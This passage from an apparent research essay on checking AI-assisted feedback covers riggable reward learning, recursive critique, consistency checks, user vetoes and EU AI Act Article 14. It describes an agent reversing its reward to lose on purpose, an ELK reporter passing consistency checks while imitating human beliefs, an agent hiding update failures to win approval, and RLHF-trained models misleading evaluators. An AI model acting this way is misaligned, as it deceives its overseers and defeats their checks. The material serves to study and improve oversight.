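Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker condition. A process is unriggable if no strategy changes the average reward function that the agent expects to learn. Suppose the parents answer independently and each is equally likely to name either career. The child then has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so it can't rig the process. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable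 because the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

An unriggable process can still fail badly. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Either way, the chance that a white victory is rewarded is one half. The agent will still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

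The example shows why comparing averages can be misleading for assisted feedback. Suppose raters accept half of all outputs at level 0 and half at level 3, but the verdict on every output is reversed. The acceptance rates match, yet d(0, 3) is 100%, so the evaluator has to compare the levels output by output.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent's goal is to follow whatever instruction will be in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the instruction itself. If its goal is instead to follow the instruction that would have been there had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't change the goal. In a comparison with level 0, an unassisted judgment plays the same role, as an estimate of what the user would have said without the assistant.

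An experiment tested this in a small simulated grid with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a parent to ask on either side. In one version, both parents always answered "doctor". The ordinary agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, its learning process gave equal weight to both careers, so it went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by what the parents would have said. A second agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said, fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

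The comparison partly favors the second agent by design, because the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. Evaluators of assisted judgments likewise have to choose a reference worth treating as correct, and they have to choose it early. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But users often discover what they want by looking at outputs, so a fixed reference also rules out changes they would welcome.

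### Whether higher levels stay accurate

If accuracy falls as help accumulates, agreement with lower levels will probably fall too. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy over several layers of critique in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They proposed that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They compare this with managers who evaluate their subordinates' assessments instead of reviewing every detail themselves.

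The researchers hired 32 people with bachelor's degrees and gave them multiple-choice questions, 64 for each task, with a limit of 20 minutes per question. At the bottom, a person or an AI model answered the question and explained the answer. The layers above it worked as follows:

1. A critic read two answers, compared them, and gave a verdict on the question. This is a critique, or C¹.
2. The next critic read the same two answers and two critiques of them, and gave a verdict (C²).
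3. A third critic also read two C² critiques and gave a verdict (C³).

When people wrote all the answers and critiques, accuracy rose with each layer. On an English reading test, it was 49.1% for answers, then 58.1%, 60.9% and 67.2% for the three layers of critique (C¹ to C³). On school mathematics, it rose from 66.3% to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8%. Part of this gain comes from extra work, because a C³ verdict draws on seven people's contributions, so Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took about as much effort. In mathematics, a vote of seven people who answered independently was right 85.9% of the time, and a vote of three C² critics was right 91.2% of the time. On the English test, the best vote scored 63.3%. C³ beat the best vote on both tests, but by fewer than three questions out of 64.

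The experiment closer to AI-assisted feedback used harder questions, on which AI models did better than the participants. Two versions of Qwen2.5, one about ten times the size of the other, wrote the answers and all the critiques up to the last layer, and a person gave the final verdict. The table shows how often that verdict was right. The averages are calculated from the paper's figures, and the paper doesn't report them.

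| Task and model | Person alone | C¹ | C² | C³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Average | 39.1% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came when people first saw the model's answers. After that, accuracy barely changed, and between C² and C³ it fell in three of the four settings. Each drop was at most three of 64 questions, so chance could explain them. People also became less useful as a check on the model. At C¹ and C², they were about 5 points more accurate than the AI output they were judging, but at C³ they were only about 2 points more accurate.

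Wen and colleagues concluded that recursive critique lets people oversee models that outperform them. Their data support a narrower claim, that people stayed slightly ahead of these models through three layers, but don't show that judging gets easier with each added layer. The researchers also left out questions that the models always or never got right, and one model wrote all the critiques in each setting, so the layers weren't separately trained assistants.

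The paper reports accuracy at each layer but not how often the layers disagreed, which is what a consistency rule would measure. The totals imply that C² and C³ verdicts differed on at least 11 of the 256 question-and-model combinations, or about 4%, although average accuracy hardly changed. The true rate could be much higher if corrections and drift canceled out.

In a further test, another AI model replaced the human judge and gave the final critique of answers to mathematics problems. More layers of critique generally helped a weak critic supervise a stronger model. When the critic was stronger than the model it supervised, a direct critique worked better, possibly because the weaker model's critiques misled it. Wen and colleagues add that current models may be poor at critique, particularly at identifying the errors that matter most.

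### Logical rules that need no reference judge

Comparisons between levels run out when nobody at a lower level is competent. Some rules still apply there, because they follow from logic instead of from another person's verdict. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write such a rule as

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In a consistency rule, if several inputs to a model f satisfy a relation P, the right answers to those inputs must satisfy a relation Q. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

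The researchers applied this to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. On 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluations of equivalent boards usually agreed closely, but in about 0.09% of cases they differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Letting the program search eight times as many moves reduced the failures found by the various chess checks only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Searching for bad cases found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

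They also tested two OpenAI models of that time on questions about the future. The table gives the share of cases in which a model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
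| Totals and records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities fit together (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The stronger model was more consistent, but it did little better on the most complicated rule. The last column matters for using consistency as a training penalty, because prompting GPT-4 to obey one rule made it obey that rule but do no better on the others.

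Evaluators can apply such rules to assisted raters. A rater's choice between two answers shouldn't depend on which one comes first. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Adding a mistake to an answer shouldn't raise its rating. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions, it broke a similar rule for 78 of 1,560 suspects, refusing them bail when it would have granted it to a suspect with a worse criminal record. Participants in the sandwiching experiments used similar reasoning when they caught a model contradicting itself.

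### When the judgments are consistent and wrong

The main objection to consistency rules is that judgments can agree with each other and still be wrong. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that a model that passes their checks may still make errors. Consistency rules cannot detect a bias that the raters and every assistant share, such as a preference for long answers.

However, if the question has a right answer, a disagreement between two levels always proves that at least one of them is wrong. If they give different yes/no verdicts on a share d of outputs, their error rates add up to at least d, so at least one level is wrong on d/2 or more of the outputs. In the example with five levels, a 20% gap means that either the unassisted raters or the level-5 raters are wrong at least 10% of the time, even if nobody can tell which. If d is zero, this minimum is also zero, and the evaluator learns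 nothing from it.

The objection becomes more serious if an AI has learned to agree with people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. Developers train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening, using simple cases in which people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. One translates what the AI has worked out into human terms, and the other answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. Their answers would differ only when a thief tampers with the camera so skillfully that nobody watching could tell.

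An assistant that agrees with unassisted raters on every easy output could be reporting either the truth or what people believe. Comparing it with level 0 can't distinguish the two, because they are the same on those outputs.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing inconsistencies across many inputs, with a term that has the same form as the training penalty above:

loss = loss on questions with known answers + λ × inconsistency.

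A person could compare two situations with nearly identical actions, where tampering is obvious in only one. If a reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, it is probably reporting what people would notice.

Statistical patterns can also reveal that a reporter is imitating people. Suppose a certain sequence of actions has a 49% chance of causing tampering, but people don't know this and put the chance at 1%. The chance that the vault really stops the thief is 1%. The camera will then show a safe diamond about half the time. A reporter that imitates people treats tampering and a safe diamond as equally good explanations, so it reports each in about 25% of all cases but almost never reports both. The two events are actually independent, so at those rates they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The pattern is suspicious only across many answers, because each answer looks reasonable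 by itself.

They then found that a reporter could get around their proposal by learning to give whatever answers pass the consistency checks people can apply. They suspected that such a strategy always exists, but couldn't settle whether it would take more computation than honest reporting, in which case training might still favor honesty. They described their argument against the proposal as far from conclusive. They also found it unclear how to define consistency in general, since a good definition has to tolerate human mistakes without becoming meaningless. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a related evasion, in which a reporter still imitates people, but in a disguised form that additional training tests fail to expose.

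This makes it hard for developers to combine the check and the penalty. Once the penalty has trained a reward model to agree with unassisted raters, its agreement with them is much weaker evidence that nothing has drifted. Developers can keep some rules out of training and use them only for testing. The GPT-4 results suggest that a system trained on one rule may still break others, so the held-out rules could still reveal errors. Christiano and colleagues also suggest choosing at random which inputs to compare, so that a dishonest reporter would have to prepare for an enormous number of possible comparisons.

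## The user's power to overrule assisted conclusions

A consistency check can show that two levels of assistance disagree, but someone still has to decide which is right. One option is to let the user decide. A veto is the user's power to set aside something the assistance has produced. For example, the user can reject an assistant's claim that an answer is rude, its suggested rating of 6 out of 7, or its judgment that one of two replies is better. Vetoes don't require experts, planted flaws or a second group of raters, but they do require users who notice when a conclusion isn't what they wanted.

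### How a veto changes the training data

Suppose an assistant helps a user compare two answers, A and B, and developers train a reward model on the comparison. The user can overrule the assistant at three points:

- The user rejects a critique. The assistant claims that A contradicts itself, and the user rereads A and finds that it doesn't. The reward model never sees the critique, only the final choice between A and B, so the rejection matters only if the critique would have decided that choice. Developers can also keep the rejected critique as a bad example for training the assistant.
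- The user changes a suggested rating. The assistant suggests 6 for A and 5 for B. If the user lowers A to 4, B wins and the label flips. If the user lowers A to 5.5, A still wins, and a reward model trained on comparisons learns exactly what it would have learned from the suggestion.
- The user discards the verdict. The user then either records the opposite choice or leaves the pair without a label.

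Before collecting vetoes, developers have to decide whether a veto reverses a label or discards it, because a mistaken reversal teaches the reward model the opposite preference, while a missing label teaches it nothing. They also have to store the assistant's suggestion next to the user's answer, because final labels alone don't show which suggestions users overruled.

Users may leave fewer answers blank than they should. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who saw AI advice were less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. The money made people more cautious, with or without advice, and those who could choose whether to see the advice asked for it much less often when money was at stake.

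### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law treats the power to overrule an AI system as a safeguard. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an entry in its online guide to the AI Act, gives the current wording, which covers high-risk systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as hiring and border control or those built into certain regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can, where appropriate, decide not to use them or "disregard, override or reverse" their output. Overseers must also be able to stop the system and to stay alert to automation bias, which the law describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

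The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police work, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties don't apply yet. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

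Rating chatbot answers to train a reward model would not usually count as high-risk, so Article 14 matters here mainly as a model of what a veto should include. It sets out what overseers must be able to do, but not how often they must succeed. A provider might try to comply with a button and a warning, but warnings didn't stop the raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study from following wrong verdicts. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an official who has 90 seconds for each file will probably overrule very little, however clearly the manual explains automation bias.

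### How often people overrule wrong advice

In controlled experiments, people overrule a good deal of right advice as well as wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 listings, with photographs, technical details and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the correct verdicts, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right on 75% of them.

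Participants overruled the advice on 30.5% of the listings. They overruled wrong advice on 9.7% of all listings and right advice on 20.8%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. They overruled about 39% of all the wrong advice and 28% of all the right advice.

Showing people more of the AI's work made them overrule it less, whether its advice was right or wrong. Those who saw only a verdict overruled 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the right advice. Others saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, each with an explanation, and they overruled 35% of the wrong advice and 23% of the right advice. They were more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%), but only because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Someone who never overruled it would have scored 75%.

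Participants became more willing to accept the overall advice when the two separate verdicts agreed, although the advice was no more accurate in those cases. Showing them that the verdicts disagreed didn't change their decisions. A user looking for reasons to overrule an assistant may therefore take agreement between its verdicts as proof that the advice is right, but that agreement is a weak check when both verdicts come from the same model.

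### Deciding before seeing the advice

The participants in the car experiment saw the advice together with the listing. If people commit to a judgment first, the advice can't shape their first impression, and any later change of mind leaves a record. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. They switched in about a third of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, and in only about half of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right.

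People held on to their first judgment more firmly in a much larger study. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyzed ten datasets containing over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. People's own judgment differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. They kept their answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. For some datasets, the researchers inferred these rates from a control group that worked without advice.

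The 80% makes the veto look stronger than it is, because it covers only the clashes. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, but people disagreed with it in only 13%. In the other 10%, they had already made the same mistake and had no reason to object. By a rough calculation, people overruled

0.80 × 13/23 ≈ 45%

of all the wrong advice, which isn't much more than the 39% in the car experiment. They also overruled about 18% of all the right advice (0.66 × 21/77). The tasks differ too much to credit either difference to the order of events.

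Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with one that never asks people to respond to advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person, who also works without the AI's advice, breaks the tie. Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. Then

accuracy with a tiebreaker = h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h.

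The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, only the person is right and the tiebreaker confirms it, and in the third, only the AI is right and the tiebreaker sides with it. For a user with a veto, the final factors in the last two terms change to the share k of right answers that the user keeps and the share s of better answers that the user adopts:

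accuracy with a veto = h × m + h × (1 − m) × k + (1 − h) × m × s.

If people are right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, the measured rates (k = 0.80 and s = 0.34) give the veto an accuracy of about 75%, which is worse than the AI alone. The tiebreaker's accuracy is about 83%. In the real data, the tiebreaker won on all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, but it required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases.

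The comparison looks less one-sided for detecting drift. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, against 80% for people defending their own judgment. The tiebreaker procedure gains accuracy by accepting more right conclusions, but it also accepts more wrong ones. The second person is also a stranger to the user, and although a second dermatologist can settle whether a mole is dangerous, a second reader can't settle whether a letter sounds the way its sender wants.

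A fair test of the user's veto would start with the judgments users are surest of. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) recorded how confident each of 420 students was in several answers, then had an assistant argue against the right answer that the student was surest of, where confidence averaged 95%. The assistant had argued for the right answer in every earlier round for some students and in none for others. Evaluators could use the same procedure on assisted ratings, because users who give up a correct judgment they were nearly certain of can't be relied on to protect their less settled ones.

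### What a veto achieves on 1,000 conclusions

Suppose assisted evaluation produces 1,000 yes/no conclusions, of which 50 have drifted from what the users want and the rest are sound. Users can veto any conclusion, and they veto 40% of the drifted ones and 2% of the sound ones.

| | Rejected | Left standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

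Only 20 of the 39 rejections are right, even though these users are careful. They reject 40% of drifted conclusions, which is close to what the experiments found, but they reject only 2% of sound ones, which is far better than in the experiments. At the 28% rate in the car experiment, users would reject 266 sound conclusions along with the 20 drifted ones.

The veto's effect on the reward model depends on how developers record rejections. If each rejection reverses the label, the 20 right rejections correct 20 labels and the 19 wrong ones introduce 19 new errors, which leaves 49 wrong labels instead of 50. If each rejection deletes the label, 30 wrong labels remain among 961, or 3.1%. If developers send all 39 rejected conclusions to someone who judges them correctly, 30 wrong labels remain among 1,000, but this takes 39 extra judgments.

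Reversal helps only if it repairs more labels than it spoils. If D is the share of conclusions that have drifted, c the share of those that users catch and f the share of sound conclusions that they wrongly reject, the condition is

D × c > (1 − D) × f.

Suppose users overrule 40% of the conclusions on which the assistant misled them (c) and 2% of the sound ones (f). Automatically reversing the label each time they overrule a conclusion then repairs more labels than it spoils only if the assistant misleads them on more than about 4.8% of conclusions (D). With a better assistant that misleads them on only 2%, the same users would repair 8 labels and spoil about 20 in every 1,000. Automatic reversal therefore becomes more harmful as assistance improves, even if users stay just as attentive.

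The 30 wrong conclusions that users did not overrule are also the worst ones to train on. Users had the chance to object and saw nothing wrong, so these conclusions probably share features that users find convincing. A reward model can learn those shared features more easily than it can learn from 30 random mistakes.

### Why a falling veto rate is ambiguous

Developers will be tempted to read fewer vetoes as progress. But suppose that rejections in the example fall from 39 to 24. At least three different changes could explain it:

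| What changed | Drifted conclusions | Drift caught | Sound conclusions rejected | All rejections | Drift left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 | 30 |
| The assistant misleads users less often | 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| Users catch 10% of drift instead of 40% | 50 | 5 | 19 | 24 | 45 |
| Users wrongly reject 0.4% instead of 2% | 50 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 30 |

The number of rejections is the same in the last three rows, but the remaining drift ranges from 6 to 45. A rising rejection rate is also hard to interpret, because users may have noticed more drift or may have stopped listening to the assistant after one bad experience.

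*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) offers some evidence of the second reaction. In this experiment, people stated their beliefs before seeing an AI's recommendation. (DGP stands for data-generating process, the hidden mechanism behind what participants saw.) Sometimes the AI contradicted a belief that a person held with at least 90% confidence, and the person hardly changed it. On the task after such a round, participants adjusted their beliefs in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. The researchers call this only suggestive, because most of these rounds come from people who rarely change their minds.

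Evaluators can tell the explanations apart if they measure c and f separately. They can mix conclusions with planted errors into a user's ordinary work to estimate c. For f, they can add conclusions that the user approved earlier, without assistance and with plenty of time. If V is the share of all conclusions that users veto, then V = D × c + (1 − D) × f, and solving for the share that has drifted gives

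D = (V − f) / (c − f).

In the row where users have become inattentive, V is 2.4%, c is 10% and f is 2%, so D is 5% and the assistant hasn't improved at all. If c were still 40%, the same veto rate would imply that only about 1% of conclusions have drifted. When V is close to f, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in f. In the 1% case, measuring f as 2.2% instead of 2% would halve the estimate. The value of c may also be wrong, because planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the drift an assistant causes.

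### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Some drift escapes the veto because the user never sees any sign of it. The theory of feedback under partial observation deals with this case by changing one assumption in the standard model of human feedback. The standard model takes for granted that the evaluator sees everything that happened. In the revised version, the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a camera image or a log file, and has to infer what probably lies behind it. If G(s) is the true value of a course of events s, an evaluator who sees o will judge it by

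believed value = Σ P(s | o) × G(s),

where the sum covers every course of events that could have produced o, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks it is. Two courses of events that produce the same observation receive the same judgment, however different they are. An evaluator who accepts one also has to accept the other.

Suppose an AI agent updates the accounting software in a small office, and the owner sees only the agent's log. A working update is worth 1 to her. A reported failure is worth 0, since she can call someone to fix it, and an unreported failure is worth −1, because she won't find out until the end of the tax year. From experience, she thinks a clean log means a working update nine times out of ten, so the believed value of a clean log is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

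Compare two agents that each get 70% of updates to work. One reports its failures and the other hides them.

| | Reports failures | Hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| True average value | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average value as the owner sees it | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| Updates that the owner rejects | 30% | 0% |

Training on the owner's judgments favors the agent that hides its failures, so her veto rate falls to zero. She reasons correctly about each log, and she would find nothing to reject by rereading them.

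The gap between true and believed value always has two parts:

believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

For the agent that hides failures, the owner overestimates 30% of the updates by 1.8 each and underestimates the other 70% by 0.2 each, so a real performance of 0.4 appears to be 0.4 + 0.54 − 0.14 = 0.8. If training moves an agent from the best real performance to the best apparent performance, the evaluator must therefore come to overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Theorists call greater overestimation deceptive inflation when the agent's apparent performance improves, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone. Less underestimation is harmless by itself, but it can take time away from real work, as when an agent spends half its time documenting updates that already work. Theorists call that overjustification.

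AI assistance can widen what the evaluator sees. An assistant could open the accounting software, run a test and report that it crashes, and the owner could then reject the update. But if she reads only the assistant's report, she can't object to anything it leaves out. To be able to overrule the assistant, she needs access to the underlying records, and somebody has to check them now and then even when the conclusion looks fine. In principle, developers could also correct for what the evaluator can't see by modeling what she believes when she sees each observation, but they would have to know those beliefs accurately.

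### Drift that the user has accepted

A veto can also fail when the user sees everything, because someone who has been persuaded by the assistant's arguments won't want to overrule it. The three assisted raters in the example about music and hormones were free to reject Claude's arguments, and none did. Time to reflect doesn't reliably help. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after 20 minutes of research.

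Training may make this more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators approved a model's wrong answers more often after it was trained on feedback meant to reflect human approval. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two versions of a reading task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming problems.

The size of this effect is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the 2024 study's code cut the stories in the reading task so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The reward model didn't see the stories, so it could reward only what sounded plausible. When they repeated the training for one version of the reading task with a newer model, the full stories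 and a few other changes, the share of right answers rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the other models. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary training weakens people's ability to reject wrong answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

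Evaluators can look for this kind of drift by recording the user's judgment before the assistant gives advice, then comparing it with the assistant's conclusion and the user's final decision. If the user started with A, the assistant argued for B and the user ended with B, the record shows that the assistance changed the outcome even though the user never overruled the assistant. Evaluators can give a sample of such cases to judges who haven't seen the advice. This method won't find drift in users whose first judgments the assistant has already shaped over months of use, because they will start with B.

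### The case for letting the user decide

If only accuracy matters, the evidence for letting users overrule the AI is weak. People in the car experiment would have done better if they had never overruled it. But accuracy was a fair measure there only because a price is either reasonable or not, whereas many of the judgments that train AI systems are about what somebody wants.

Suppose a woman asks an AI for help with a speech for her father's funeral, and it writes two versions, one with a joke about his driving and one without. An assistant rates the version without the joke as more dignified, and every speechwriter she could ask might agree. She keeps the joke because he used to tell it himself. No expert could show that she is mistaken about the speech she wants. Her veto is the reference in this case, so any other check would have to agree with it, and there would be no independent way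 to apply a rule of always following the more accurate judge.

She could also be wrong about a fact in the same speech. If the assistant corrects the year her father moved to the city and she rejects the correction from memory, somebody can check whether she is right. Developers can let an objection about what the user wants reverse the label, and send an objection about a fact to a second person who hasn't seen either answer, as in the procedure that Berger and colleagues tested. The distinction isn't always clear, since people often reject a plan because of a false belief about what it would cost them.

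Asking for a short reason makes vetoes more useful. A reason such as "He told it himself" gives evaluators a standard nobody had listed, and they can then look for other outputs where assistants penalized personal details.

The argument applies only to the person the system serves, and the people who label training data are usually paid contractors. A contractor who overrules an assistant's rating of the funeral speech expresses a stranger's taste, which may be no closer to the daughter's than the assistant's. Developers could collect vetoes from real users instead. But if they train the assistant to receive fewer vetoes, they reward it for being convincing as well as for being right, an incentive that Chandna and colleagues say has already caused trouble in commercial systems. One way around this is to apply a user's veto immediately to that user's own output, and to keep a random share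 of vetoes out of training for evaluators to use as a test.
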